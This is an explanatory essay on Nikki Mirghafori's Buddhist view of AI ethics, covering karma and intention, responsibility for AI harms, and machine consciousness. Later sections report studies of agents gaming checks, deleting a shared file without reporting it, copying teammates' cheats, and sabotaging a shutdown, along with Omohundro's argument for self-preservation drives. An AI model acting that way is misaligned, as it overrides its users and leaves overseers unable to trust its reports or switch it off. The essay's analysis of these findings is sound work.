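# Nikki Mirghafori on Buddhist ethics and artificial intelligence

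## Mirghafori's work and public statements on AI

Nikki Mirghafori is a computer scientist and Buddhist teacher in California. She earned a doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, with research on speech recognition. She later became a teacher in the Theravada tradition, the branch of Buddhism that prevails in Sri Lanka, Myanmar and Thailand. Since 2017 she has drawn on both fields to talk and write about artificial intelligence. She repeatedly argues that the moral questions about AI are mostly questions about people: what they intend when they build and use it, whom it harms and whom it serves.

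Mirghafori has given her views on Buddhist ethics and AI in a public dialogue, a few magazine essays, podcast interviews and online events, but has not written a treatise on the subject. Most of this material was meant for Buddhists or managers rather than AI researchers.

### From speech recognition to teaching

Mirghafori grew up in Tehran, reading the poets Rumi and Hafez in Farsi. In an essay for the online magazine Buddhistdoor Global, she traced her affection for computers to 1974, when she was four. Her mother's cousin brought home a long dot-matrix banner with Mirghafori's name on it, and she thought it was a present from the computer that had printed it. As an undergraduate, she read about neural networks, programs built from simple connected units loosely modelled on brain cells, and chose AI because it seemed a way to study how the mind works. She minored in philosophy and psychology.

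She gave that account in a May 2024 interview on the podcast Return on Intelligence, titled *Unpacking the Ethics and Quelling Fears of AI with Nikki Mirgahfori* (the misspelling is the podcast's). She said she had received her doctorate almost 26 years earlier, which would be around 1998. Her research included training language models, statistical predecessors of the systems behind today's chatbots. After a few years at Silicon Valley startups, she returned to Berkeley, where she led research collaborations, supervised doctoral students and taught. Her biography for *AI and Grief*, a podcast episode from AI and Faith, an interfaith group concerned with AI ethics, lists several patents and more than 40 publications in machine learning, speech recognition and probabilistic modelling.

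According to a profile in the American Buddhist magazine Tricycle, Mirghafori first took up breath meditation and guided imagery in graduate school to support a loved one who had cancer. A few years later an unexplained illness left her exhausted, and a friend suggested a silent retreat. Her first ten-day retreat was with Jack Kornfield, one of the best-known American teachers of insight meditation, a practice of close attention to body and mind. She eventually took a year's leave from Berkeley to practise, found at the end that she was not finished, and sat retreats of up to three months.

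In 2008 the Burmese master Pa Auk Sayadaw, with whom she had studied deep concentration and a detailed analytical form of insight practice, authorised her and instructed her to teach. She told nobody for years. Kornfield invited her into a four-year teacher training in 2012, and in 2016 she received a second authorisation through it. She now teaches at Spirit Rock Meditation Center in Woodacre, where she has also served on the board, and at the Insight Meditation Center in Redwood City. (Tricycle's introduction to her 2017 dialogue places the second centre in Barre, Massachusetts. That is a mistake, probably a confusion with the Insight Meditation Society, which is in Barre and where she sat some of her long retreats.)

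Her biographies still describe her as an AI scientist, and the host of the May 2024 interview introduced her as a current instructor at Berkeley. A few minutes later, Mirghafori told Return on Intelligence that she no longer taught there, and that she had been engaged with the ethics of AI for some years but "not hands on research at this point". A chronic illness had limited her energy, she said, and she had devoted what she had to practice and teaching. Her distance from current research affects how much weight her technical judgements can carry. She knows from experience how engineers choose what a system should optimise, and she worked on neural networks and language models long before most commentators had heard of either, but she has not built the large models of the 2020s.

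Mirghafori has connected her two careers through not-self, the Buddhist teaching that a person has no fixed inner owner, only processes that depend on one another. She told Tricycle that her AI work had given her an empirical grasp of this teaching. What looks like an intelligent self, she said, consists of biological, psychological and cultural causes, "akin to lines of code".

### Statements on AI, 2017 to 2025

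Mirghafori's name is on at least nine public statements on AI. Any account of her position has to rely mostly on the five that exist as continuous text.

The earliest is a dialogue with her old friend Steve Omohundro, a scientist known for his work on beneficial AI. They spoke on 2 November 2017 at the California Institute of Integral Studies in San Francisco, and Tricycle published the text. It contains her fullest treatment of karma, the Buddhist account of intentional action and its results. Anyone quoting it should check who is speaking, because Mirghafori asks many of the questions and Omohundro supplies most of the material on the AI industry, including the investment figures, the robot tax, the universal basic income and the idea of AI-assisted voting. Her own contributions are about intention, habit, responsibility and consciousness.

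Mirghafori published two essays in 2019. "The Path of Practice in our Digital Age" appeared on 21 March in Buddhistdoor Global's special issue *Buddhism and Tech* (2019). It rejects the fear of superintelligent machines and discusses compulsive browsing, online bullying and the trade in personal data. In August, the Buddhist magazine Lion's Roar published *How AI Really Threatens Us* (2019). According to the summary on Lion's Roar's page *Nikki Mirghafori*, the essay argues that AI doesn't need a mind of its own to threaten human freedom, because the flawed human minds behind it are enough.

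Her next dated appearance on the subject was an hour-long online event that Tricycle held on 17 November 2022, thirteen days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Everything she had published on AI by then dates from the period of recommendation systems, voice assistants and the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The event announcement includes the questions of whether AI could become conscious and how it was already affecting human agency, but not her answers.

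In January 2024 she recorded an interview for the podcast Deep Transformation, which released it on 4 April. The timed show notes list some of the topics (whether AI can improve itself, how to meet the issue with equanimity, why she prefers the phrase "benevolent AI" to "compassionate AI"). They don't give enough detail to establish her reasons.

The transcript of the May 2024 Return on Intelligence interview is her longest recent statement whose wording can be checked. The host, Rich Fernandez, asked about work and leadership as well as ethics, so she discusses biased hiring software, voice cloning, data protection, pressure from investors and the distinction between existing AI and a hypothetical general intelligence. The transcript is rough. It renders "Theravada Buddhism" once as "terrified in Buddhism", and repeatedly renders "narrow AI", her term for systems that depend on people to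 define their task, as "and AI" or "an AI". The second error can reverse the apparent meaning of a sentence, because her argument depends on the contrast between narrow and general systems.

Three more statements date from 2025. In *How to Practice Mindfulness in the Digital Age*, a Lion's Roar essay of 31 July, Mirghafori (2025) coined the word "TechSati" for mindfulness of technology, from the Pali word *sati*, "mindfulness". Most of the essay is about email, scrolling and the body at a desk, with one short paragraph on ChatGPT. The conversation with AI and Faith, which Mirghafori also advises, covered mind-uploading, digital immortality and "griefbots", programs that imitate a dead person. It exists as a recording with a written summary. Tricycle held another online event on 15 October and announced it by asking what people want to hand over to AI and whether they can do so "without giving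 up more than we bargained for". The announcement, like the one for the 2022 event, does not include her answers.

Over these eight years, her focus moves closer to the individual user. The 2017 dialogue covers soldiers, nurses, voters and the distribution of wealth. The 2019 essays are about technology companies and the people who use their products, the 2024 interview is about companies and their leaders, and the 2025 essay is about a person alone with a screen. Some of this shift must come from the venues, since readers expect personal advice from a meditation column, and audiences expect forecasts from a public dialogue on technology. The 2025 essay's focus on the individual does not mean she has abandoned her earlier claim that designers carry most of the responsibility.

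### What the talk archives contain

Mirghafori has given far more dharma talks (spoken Buddhist teachings) than interviews on AI. Two free archives hold many of the recordings. Dharma Seed's *Nikki Mirghafori's Dharma Talks* lists 135 talks and guided meditations at Spirit Rock from October 2013 to March 2024. None of the titles mention AI, computers or technology. The closest are two talks from October 2018 on being a scientist of one's own mind, the first from a retreat on meditation and modern science.

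AudioDharma, the archive of the Insight Meditation Center, also has no title on AI in its listings for October 2017 to May 2019, mid-August to the end of September 2020, November 2020 to June 2021, spring 2022, and September 2023 to November 2024. No title in either archive's listings for these dates names the five precepts, the basic ethical rules for lay Buddhists.

Mirghafori's talks are mostly about kindness and death. About fifteen of the Spirit Rock titles contain the word *metta* (loving-kindness or goodwill), and about fifteen concern death or dying, such as "This could be my last breath". Four of her 25 retreats there were on contemplating death. At the Insight Meditation Center, most of the recordings belong to "Happy Hour", a regular session of guided goodwill practice. It was still running on 20 April, when Mirghafori's *Happy Hour* (2026) discussed "ennobling" metta. This background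 shows in her statements on AI, as when Fernandez asked her about ethical AI in 2024 and she suggested judging a business decision as if from one's deathbed.

A smaller group of talks covers the ethical ideas that she brings to technology:

- On intention and karma, "Karma as empowerment: this moment's intentional action conditions the next" (15 June 2015) and "Time is Short: Aligning Our Life with our Intentions" (11 January 2016), both at Spirit Rock, and a five-part series on karma that AudioDharma's *Nikki Mirghafori* dates from 16 May 2022.
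- On ethics in general, "Examining Reality: Preparing Ourselves by Grounding in Ethical Integrity" (24 May 2017).
- On work, the two-part "Wise Livelihood: Work As Practice" at Spirit Rock on 27 January 2019, and "Wise Livelihood" the next day, in the AudioDharma listing.
- On speech, "The Crucial and Everyday Practice of Wise Speech" (22 January 2023).

In August 2020 she also led a series connecting metta with the Eightfold Path, the Buddha's outline of training in wisdom, conduct and meditation. Mirghafori's *Happy Hour* (2020) covered wise intention on 14 August, and AudioDharma lists sessions on wise speech (17 August), wise action (19 August) and wise livelihood (21 August).

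A title is weak evidence of what a speaker says in a forty-minute talk. Given her history, Mirghafori could easily have used an AI company as an example in a talk on livelihood. The January 2019 talks are the best place to start looking, since she gave them two months before the first of her essays on technology. Still, AI is clearly a side subject in her teaching.

### The precepts, four factors of the path, and compassion

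Her statements on AI draw on old ideas. The definitions below come from the Pali texts, not from those statements.

The five precepts are undertakings to refrain from killing living beings, taking what is not given, sexual misconduct, false speech, and intoxicants that cloud the mind. The first covers animals as well as humans. Lay Buddhists adopt the precepts voluntarily as rules of training, not as commandments from a god, and a person who breaks one resumes the training. All five are based on non-harm (*ahimsa* or *avihimsa*), the commitment not to injure living beings, including oneself.

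Four factors of the Eightfold Path apply the same concern to more of life. English translations usually call them "right", while Mirghafori's talk titles tend to use "wise". The Saccavibhanga Sutta, a discourse that analyses the Buddha's basic teaching, defines right action as refraining from killing, stealing and sexual misconduct, which repeats the first three precepts. Right speech is much broader than the fourth precept, which prohibits lying, because it also rules out divisive speech, harsh speech and idle chatter. Another discourse adds that good speech is timely, true, gentle, beneficial and spoken with goodwill, so an accurate statement can still fall short of the standard.

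The Saccavibhanga Sutta says little about right livelihood beyond that one gives up wrong livelihood and lives by right livelihood. Another text names five trades that a lay follower should avoid: weapons, living beings, meat, intoxicants and poisons. A third describes wrong livelihood by how people work rather than what they sell, and lists deceit, wheedling, hinting, belittling others and using gain to pursue more gain. A software engineer could therefore pass one of these two tests and fail the other.

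Right intention concerns the mind before anyone acts, so it has no counterpart among the precepts. Its three parts are renunciation (a readiness to let go of craving), goodwill and harmlessness. In the Dvedhavitakka Sutta, the Buddha recalls that before his awakening he sorted his thoughts into two classes, putting thoughts of sensual desire, ill will and cruelty in one and thoughts of renunciation, goodwill and harmlessness in the other. He observes that whatever a person often thinks about becomes the inclination of the mind. Intention in this sense is partly a habit, and a person can train it.

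Compassion (*karuna*) is the wish that beings be free from suffering. It is one of four attitudes that Theravada Buddhists cultivate in meditation, along with metta (the wish that beings be well), joy in other people's happiness, and equanimity. Non-harm can require only restraint, but compassion responds to suffering that someone else may have caused. The Visuddhimagga, the standard Theravada manual of the fifth century, names cruelty as the opposite of compassion and sorrow as the state that people easily mistake for it. Mirghafori gave a Happy Hour session on much the same point, listed on AudioDharma as "Cultivating Compassion without Grasping onto Pain", on 21 October 2024.

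## Intention and responsibility for what AI does

Mirghafori's argument about who is responsible for what AI does takes up only a few sentences of her 2017 dialogue with Omohundro, and it starts from karma. In the text Tricycle published, she explained that karma means "action", that Buddhists count thoughts and speech as actions, and that the same action can have different karmic consequences if the intention differs. Her example was a thief and a doctor who each slit open somebody's stomach.

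When the conversation reached robots, she applied this to machines. Set out as premises and a conclusion, her reasoning was:

1. Karma depends on intention.
2. Automatic systems have no intention in the sense in which humans have it.
3. So the karmic results of what these systems do "rest with the creators", even when an AI program brings them about.

She introduced the conclusion with "I'd surmise", so it is a conjecture rather than a doctrine. The second premise depends partly on whether a machine could have a mind, and she doubts that one could.

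Mirghafori also considered the case of someone who unplugs an intelligent robot. She asked whether that person wants to rob a bank or to stop the robot from doing harm, and said that the karma rests in the intention. This part of her view holds up whether or not machines have minds, since a would-be bank robber has a bad intention even if the robot feels nothing.

The conclusion about creators is less secure because it doesn't follow from the two premises, that karma requires intention and that a program has none. These imply only that the program has no karma. To reach a conclusion about the creators, Mirghafori also needs the premise that the program carries out something they intended. That is plausible for a robot soldier, whose designers mean it to kill, but much less plausible for a system that does something its designers never wanted.

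### Neutral technology and amplification

Mirghafori also said in the dialogue that "the technology itself is agnostic", so the karma depends on whether people use it for good or for evil. This seems to make users responsible, although she had just said that the results rest with the creators. The two statements are consistent if creators answer for their intentions in designing the technology and users answer for theirs in using it. She seems to have said roughly this in January 2024, since the show notes to Deep Transformation's *Bringing Ethics and Wisdom to AI* record her view that ethical use depends on both creators and users.

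She also claimed that AI amplifies what people intend "by orders of magnitude". For example, a wealthy person could control huge numbers of AI soldiers, or a society could have huge numbers of AI nurses. She added that people have a say in this as voters, whether they are technologists or consumers.

The claim about amplification is the better of the two, and it doesn't require technology to be neutral. But technology amplifies mistakes as well as intentions. A doctor who miscalculates a dose harms one patient, while the same error in software used by a thousand hospitals could harm many, even though the programmer's intention is no worse than the doctor's. So if karma follows intention, it is a poor guide to how much harm AI can do.

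An obvious objection to neutrality is that a design can favour some uses whatever the user intends. Omohundro had given an example a few minutes earlier. Amazon's voice assistant Alexa doesn't require a "please" or "thank you", and parents were complaining that their children had begun to order friends and family about in the same tone. The children didn't mean to become rude, and presumably no programmer wanted them to. Mirghafori took up the example as a case of karma working through habit. Her example of soldiers and nurses raises a similar difficulty. Neural networks in general may be neutral between the two, but a finished robot soldier is not, because even a kind owner could not use it for nursing.

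Recent safety tests also found tendencies in an AI model that don't come from its users. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the company's safety tests of AI models, gives Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen a rate of 17.0% for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy) and 30.7% for dark patterns (tactics that steer people against their own interests).

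Other Buddhist writers have been less willing to call technology neutral. Peter Hershock, a philosopher interviewed by AI & Faith, has long distinguished tools from technologies. He argues that people can pick up a tool or put it down, but a technology is a system of relations that changes what people value, even if they never use the tool. A Tricycle essay on AI harm attributes the global race to build AI largely to commercial interests and the desire for power.

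Mirghafori could answer that a person's intention lies behind every design, so any bias in the product results from its creator's karma. That would preserve her theory of intention, but she could no longer call the product "agnostic", because it would carry its creator's purposes to everyone who used it.

### Karma as intention in the Pali texts

The first premise has very good textual support. In the Anguttara Nikaya (AN 6.63), the Buddha says, "Intention, I tell you, is kamma" (translation from Access to Insight's *Intentional action*; *kamma* is the Pali form of "karma"). He adds that a person who intends then acts through body, speech and mind. Jayarava (2010), in *Action and Intention*, describes the line as equating karma with *cetana*, the Pali word for intention or volition. Later Theravada analysts treated *cetana* as part of every moment of consciousness. On their account, a system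 without consciousness couldn't have *cetana*, however purposeful its behaviour looked, as Mirghafori's second premise requires.

In the longer extract from the same discourse in *Readings*, a collection of passages on karma, the Buddha classifies karma by the realm in which a person will experience it, from hell to the heavenly worlds, and its results by when they arise. Karmic results happen to the person who acted. In another discourse, everyone, lay or ordained, is advised to reflect that they are "heir to" their own actions.

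"The karmic results rest with the creators" could mean that the people who build a harmful system will themselves experience the results of having built it. The texts support this reading for what the builders intended. The phrase could also mean that the builders are to blame for all the damage the system does, which is a claim about ordinary moral responsibility and needs a separate argument.

The Theravada commentaries of the fifth century show how strictly the tradition could apply the premise. They require five factors for a complete act of killing:

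- There is a living being.
- The killer knows that it is a living being.
- The killer has the thought of killing it.
- The killer makes an effort to do so.
- The being dies as a result.

Someone who steps on an insect without seeing it has therefore not killed in this sense. Canonical texts treat other offences the same way. In a discourse on intentional deeds in dhamma.gift's *Aṅguttara Nikāya*, harmful acts arise "from unwholesome volition", and a witness lies by saying "I know" when he does not know.

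The commentators also listed ways a person can kill, including ordering someone else to do it and setting a fixed device such as a trap. A trap has no intention, and whoever set it in order to kill is responsible for the killing. This is probably the closest ancient parallel to Mirghafori's view of automatic systems, although she doesn't cite it in the dialogue. It supplies the premise missing from her argument in the case of weapons, but not in the case of a machine whose makers never wanted anyone to die.

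### Harm that a developer foresees but does not intend

Suppose tests indicate that the hospital dosing software will save many lives but will occasionally recommend a fatal dose that no doctor will catch. A developer releases it anyway, sincerely hoping that nobody dies, and a patient dies. The patient was a living being, the developer knew that patients are living beings, releasing the software was an effort, and a death followed. But the developer never had the thought of killing, so by the commentaries' test this was not an act of killing.

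Mirghafori's example of the thief and the surgeon can't settle this case, because the two differ in what they are trying to do. The surgeon also foresees an injury, since every incision is one, yet most people think the surgeon does nothing wrong. A surgeon who operates drunk has the same good aim as a sober one but takes less care, and the example doesn't include that difference.

According to *Karma QA*, a set of questions and answers on karma, an intention gives good results only if it is free of greed, aversion and delusion. A well-meant intention can still rest on delusion, which easily disguises a subtle greed, and acting on it then leads to bad results. For example, a developer might believe that software is safe only because the company needs to launch it this quarter. In *Catukka Sancetana S*, Tan discusses a related passage about someone who "neither thinks nor plans" but is still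 driven by latent tendencies, and takes it to mean that karma can operate without a person's awareness.

These passages make "I didn't mean any harm" a weak defence. But the more an intention is allowed to include, such as unnoticed greed or things a person ought to have checked, the less clear the original contrast between thief and surgeon becomes.

The monastic code deals with carelessness more directly. In one case, a monk sat on a chair without looking and killed a child who was lying under a cloth. Because the monk had not intended to kill, the Buddha ruled that he had not committed the offence of killing a human being, for which the penalty is expulsion. The Buddha then made it a lesser offence for monks to sit down without checking the seat.

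The most useful Buddhist reply is probably the Buddha's advice to his son Rahula, then a novice, in Majjhima Nikaya 61. He tells Rahula to examine his actions as he would his face in a mirror. Before acting, Rahula should ask whether the act would harm himself, others or both, and refrain if it would. He should ask again while acting, and stop if he finds harm. *Reflections* (2023), a talk on this advice, explains that after acting he should consider the long-term consequences, discuss any harm with someone further along the path, and resolve not to repeat the mistake.

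Rahula has to ask what will happen as well as what he wants to happen. *Reflect on What You're Doing* (2023), another talk on the discourse, words the opening question as "What are the results you expect?" The dosing developer expected some deaths, so good intentions do not satisfy the rule. Taken literally, it might also forbid the surgeon's operation and most of medicine. The Buddha gives Rahula no method for weighing a small chance of death against many lives saved. The question about what happens during the act is easier to apply to software, because a company can watch a system in use and withdraw it.

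Mirghafori doesn't use this advice in the 2017 dialogue, and none of the 220 talk titles in Dharma Seed's full catalogue mentions Rahula. That catalogue is more recent than the Spirit Rock listing and includes two talks about technology, "Working Mindfully with Technology" (29 September 2025) and "Wise Practice in the Age of AI" (21 September 2026). If she has applied the advice to AI, she most likely did so in the second talk. Until someone checks the recording, the Rahula reply should be attributed to the tradition rather than to her.

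### AlphaGo and agents that cheat

Omohundro raised a different problem in the dialogue. Alexa, he said, mostly did what its programmers intended. But AlphaGo beat the world champion with moves that no human had ever played, and human experts then studied its games. Its programmers had determined the "general thrust" of the program without choosing the individual moves. He expected programs like this to become common. If a robot that worked this way killed somebody, he argued, one couldn't say that the programmer did it, and would have to assign culpability to the robot.

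Omohundro is right that AlphaGo's programmers didn't choose its moves, but the moves served the goal the programmers had set, which was to win at Go. An officer who orders troops to take a town is responsible for the attack even if the troops choose which streets to use. Omohundro also shifts the blame from the programmer to the robot too quickly. The programmer may have been negligent, or the fault may lie with the company that put the robot to work. And if Mirghafori is right that automatic systems have no intention, the robot is the least plausible candidate for guilt.

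Current AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, present a harder case than AlphaGo because they sometimes reach a goal by means that nobody wanted. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent satisfies an automatic check without doing the job properly. Gray Swan measured how often 20 models did this on ordinary tasks and published the results in December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the company used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

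The individual figures are imprecise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for the public ones itself. But a gap between 1% and 60% is far too large to be noise, and others have found the same behaviour. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that models cheated in its evaluations without being prompted to.

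Telling agents not to cheat helps only partly. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an experiment with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. With no instruction about cheating, the models cheated 33.0% of the time. Under the harshest prompt, which listed the forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and for four models a prompt increased cheating in some cases. The person giving the instructions had stated a good intention as explicitly as possible, and some of the agents still acted against it.

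These cases leave a gap in Mirghafori's argument. The agent has no intention in her sense, the user wanted honest work, and the developer presumably did too. If no one intended the cheating, its karmic results have no intention to attach to. She could reply that developers intend the training, which rewards agents for high scores, and that the cheating results from this training. This seems partly right, but a developer who chose a training method without foreseeing its effects is still very different from the thief.

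Developers' knowledge is a better basis for holding them responsible. Google's models range from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which suggests that a company can change the rate a great deal. A high score doesn't prove that anybody was careless, but a company that has seen the score can no longer say that the cheating was unforeseeable, and by the standard the Buddha gave Rahula it should stop and reconsider. Users have had some warning too. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public reports of misbehaving agents. An automatic classifier rated 121 of them as severe.

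### Karmic, moral and legal responsibility

Mirghafori discusses karma, while Omohundro moves from karma to culpability and the legal system. Karma, blame and liability depend on different things, so the two disagree less than they seem to.

If the agent that deleted another team's file had done so in a real company, the user who wanted more disk space would be karmically heir to that intention and any carelessness in it, and the developer would be heir to the motives for building and releasing the model. Neither would be heir to an intention to delete the file, since neither had one. Moral blame depends more on knowledge and control, such as who knew that the model took such shortcuts and who gave it permission to delete shared files. The law may not require a guilty mind at all. Many countries hold manufacturers liable for defective products whatever they intended, and a court can order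 a company to pay even though a company has no mind and, on the Buddhist account, presumably no karma.

Omohundro's own legal example fits this better than his conclusion does. He said that artists in Holland set a bot loose to shop on the dark web, that it bought ecstasy, and that the police let the exhibition finish and then arrested the bot. He appears to have been thinking of Random Darknet Shopper, a work that prosecutors in St Gallen, Switzerland, seized in January 2015. The prosecutors considered the artists' intentions and later dropped the case, on the grounds that the aim of prompting public debate justified exhibiting the drugs.

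A large AI system has thousands of contributors, and the three kinds of responsibility divide among them differently. A court can split damages by percentage. Blame doesn't have to add up to 100%, because several people may each have been able to prevent the same harm. Karma can't be divided, because each contributor has their own intention, and a large team doesn't dilute it. Vasubandhu, a non-Theravada Indian Buddhist scholar of the fourth or fifth century, concluded that in an army with a common purpose, every soldier is as guilty of killing as the one who strikes the blow. A conscript is guilty too, he wrote, unless he has resolved not to kill even to save his own life. By that reasoning, an engineer who shares the aim of an autonomous weapon project couldn't plead that they only wrote the navigation code, but one who had no idea what the code was for could.

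Harm is even harder to trace to anyone's intention when AI agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

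If different companies ran those agents, a user could be harmed by a cheat that began with a stranger's agent on another developer's model. No contributor would have intended it, and most wouldn't know about it. But the operator of the shared workspace could hide rejected cheats instead of only labelling them, and any operator who has read Vaid's results has a reason to do so.

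## Machine minds and the dangers of AI

Mirghafori's account of responsibility assumes that AI programs have no intentions of their own. Two years after the dialogue with Omohundro, she used a similar assumption to argue about danger. In her 2019 Lion's Roar essay, Mirghafori wanted to calm readers who had learned about AI from films like *2001* and *The Matrix*. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

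1. Fears of superintelligent machine overlords come mainly from the hypothesis of strong AI, on which a machine could really have a mind.
2. Strong AI is decades or centuries away by other people's estimates, and in her own view impossible, especially if it includes consciousness.
3. So people should let go of those fears and turn to weak AI and the humans who design and use it.

Weak AI, in this usage, simulates a mind without having one, just as "a computer simulation of a hurricane is not itself a hurricane". Mirghafori counted every system of the time as weak, including self-driving cars, virtual assistants and AlphaGo. She divided strong AI into two claims, that machines can think and that they can have conscious states.

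The hurricane comparison holds for only some simulations. A simulated hurricane doesn't blow off any roofs, but a program that simulates a bookkeeper's addition produces a real sum, and AlphaGo beat the world champion. Applying the comparison to consciousness assumes that consciousness is like the wind, when it might be like the sum. Danger is much more like the sum, because a program that only simulates planning a theft can still empty a bank account.

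### What Mirghafori takes from Searle

For her second step Mirghafori relied on John Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, who wrote that computers have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency". In his best-known argument, the Chinese room, someone who knows no Chinese is alone in a room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to produce answers that look like a native speaker's, without understanding any of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same rules has nothing that this person lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

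Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality, the philosophers' term for the way thoughts are about things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* contrasts this with the computing pioneer Alan Turing's view that a computer able to pass for a human in conversation should count as intelligent. A common objection to Searle is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of person, rulebook and paper. He answered that the person could memorise the rulebook and still understand nothing, but philosophers remain divided.

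Searle's claim was narrower than Mirghafori's. Ten years later, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, he wrote that humans are themselves machines that think, and that for all anyone knows a thinking machine made of silicon chips might be possible. He objected only to the idea that the right program would be enough for thought. His argument helps her reject the claim that a chatbot must understand because it talks well, but it gives little support to the claim that no machine could ever understand.

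The words she quoted come from Searle's 2014 review of *Superintelligence*, a book in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that machines much smarter than people could escape human control. In *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can’t Know"*, Hibbard (2014) quotes the preceding sentence, where Searle says that superintelligent computers rising up on their own are "not a real danger". According to Levine's summary of the review in *John Searle explains why computers will not become our overlords*, computers have no will and so, like fire or nuclear reactions, endanger people only when people misuse them. Mirghafori makes the same argument in her essay and adds Buddhist ethics to it.

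### Meditation and near-death reports

In 2017 she had given quite different grounds. In the dialogue that Tricycle published, she said she would "put a flag down in the sand" against machine consciousness, speaking more as a meditator than as a scientist. Her mind had opened in silent practice in ways she hadn't known were possible, and she didn't think a material thing could reach such states as humans can. She also cited near-death studies in which surgical patients with no brain activity, and with their eyes and ears blocked, later described what had happened around them, and staff confirmed their accounts. If these accounts are accurate, she said, it is an open question whether consciousness depends on the brain at all.

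The details fit the case of Pam Reynolds, an American musician who had an operation for a brain aneurysm in 1991. Her surgeons cooled her body, stopped her heart and drained the blood from her head. She later described the bone saw and a conversation about her blood vessels well. But both came before the surgeons stopped her heart, while she was under anaesthetic with a working brain, so she may have been partly awake.

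Later researchers tried to test such reports directly. Sam Parnia, a resuscitation specialist, and his colleagues published the AWARE study in 2014. They had put pictures on high shelves in hospital rooms, where only someone looking down from the ceiling could see them. They interviewed 140 survivors from 2,060 cardiac arrests. Two remembered seeing and hearing their own resuscitation, and the team verified one of these accounts. However, neither arrest had happened in a room with a shelf.

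In the follow-up, AWARE-II (2023), a tablet computer showed images during resuscitation while headphones played the names of fruits. Of 567 patients, 53 survived and 28 gave interviews. Eleven had memories or perceptions that suggested some consciousness. None identified the images, and one identified the fruits. Some patients' brain recordings showed near-normal activity as late as 35 to 60 minutes into resuscitation, so the brain isn't necessarily inactive when the heart has stopped.

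These numbers are too small to rule out what Mirghafori described, but they don't support it. If a patient one day identified a hidden picture while their brain was inactive, that would show that human consciousness can do without a working brain, but not that a computer can't be conscious. If consciousness doesn't come from neurons, a computer's lack of neurons is a poor reason to deny that it could be conscious. The Dalai Lama took that possibility seriously in conversations with scientists published as *Gentle Bridges* (1992), where he declined to rule out that a stream of consciousness might enter a computer if the physical conditions and the karma were right.

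The near-death reports are also hard to reconcile with Searle's view that brain processes cause the mind. Mirghafori could accept his point about programs without his point about brains, but she can't use his whole theory alongside the reports. Meditation is good evidence of what human minds can experience but much weaker evidence of what produces the experience, since a meditator could lose all sense of having a body while the body still sustains the meditation.

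Mirghafori's most useful argument on this subject is about Google's chatbot LaMDA. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that LaMDA was sentient, partly because of its answers about a Zen riddle on a broken mirror. Nervig (2024), in *What AI Means for Buddhism*, quotes Mirghafori calling LaMDA "a very, very smart parrot". She pointed out that Buddhist books are full of descriptions of enlightenment, so a program trained on them can produce one without having experienced anything. This is a good reason to give little weight to what a chatbot says about its inner life, including any denial that it has one. She also noticed that LaMDA wrongly described enlightenment as a state that people leave to help others and then return to. This point is weaker, because many conscious beginners make the same mistake.

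Mirghafori has a decent case against one kind of evidence for machine consciousness, but not much of a case that machine consciousness is impossible. Some people in the industry share her confidence. Fortune (2025) reported that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had said that AI is not conscious and never will be. Others are less sure. Closer To Truth quotes an Anthropic employee who cites "massive uncertainty" as a reason to take the question seriously. The show notes to Mirghafori's January 2024 interview on Deep Transformation include the line "We don't even know what consciousness is". If that was her view, it fits better with Omohundro's 2017 answer that he didn't know.

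### Danger without consciousness

None of this would matter much to the question of danger if a machine could be dangerous without feeling anything. Years before their dialogue, Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that it could, and that AI systems with harmless goals would not necessarily be harmless.

One of Omohundro's examples is a robot whose only goal is to win at chess. It predicts the results of its possible actions and picks the one that leads to the most wins. It can't win any more games if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It would also win less chess if somebody changed its goal to winning at draughts, so it has a reason to protect its goal. More computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to acquire some. None of this requires the robot to fear death or lust for power. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" because he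 expected them to be present unless designers explicitly counteracted them.

His reasoning applies most clearly to a system that consistently maximises one goal, and it is not obvious that today's language models do. There is some evidence of similar behaviour, though. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that tests AI for dangerous abilities, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, even though Palisade had instructed it to allow it. That rate is far too low to show a universal drive, but the result can be worrying whether or not o3 felt anything.

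Searle did consider whether behaviour might be enough. In *Searle vs Bostrom*, a 2022 online discussion, one participant quotes his answer that it doesn't matter whether a computer is conscious when it flies planes or wins at chess, but that for anyone worried about "a maliciously motivated superintelligence", the malice has to be real. He is right about malice, but the chess robot resists being switched off without having any.

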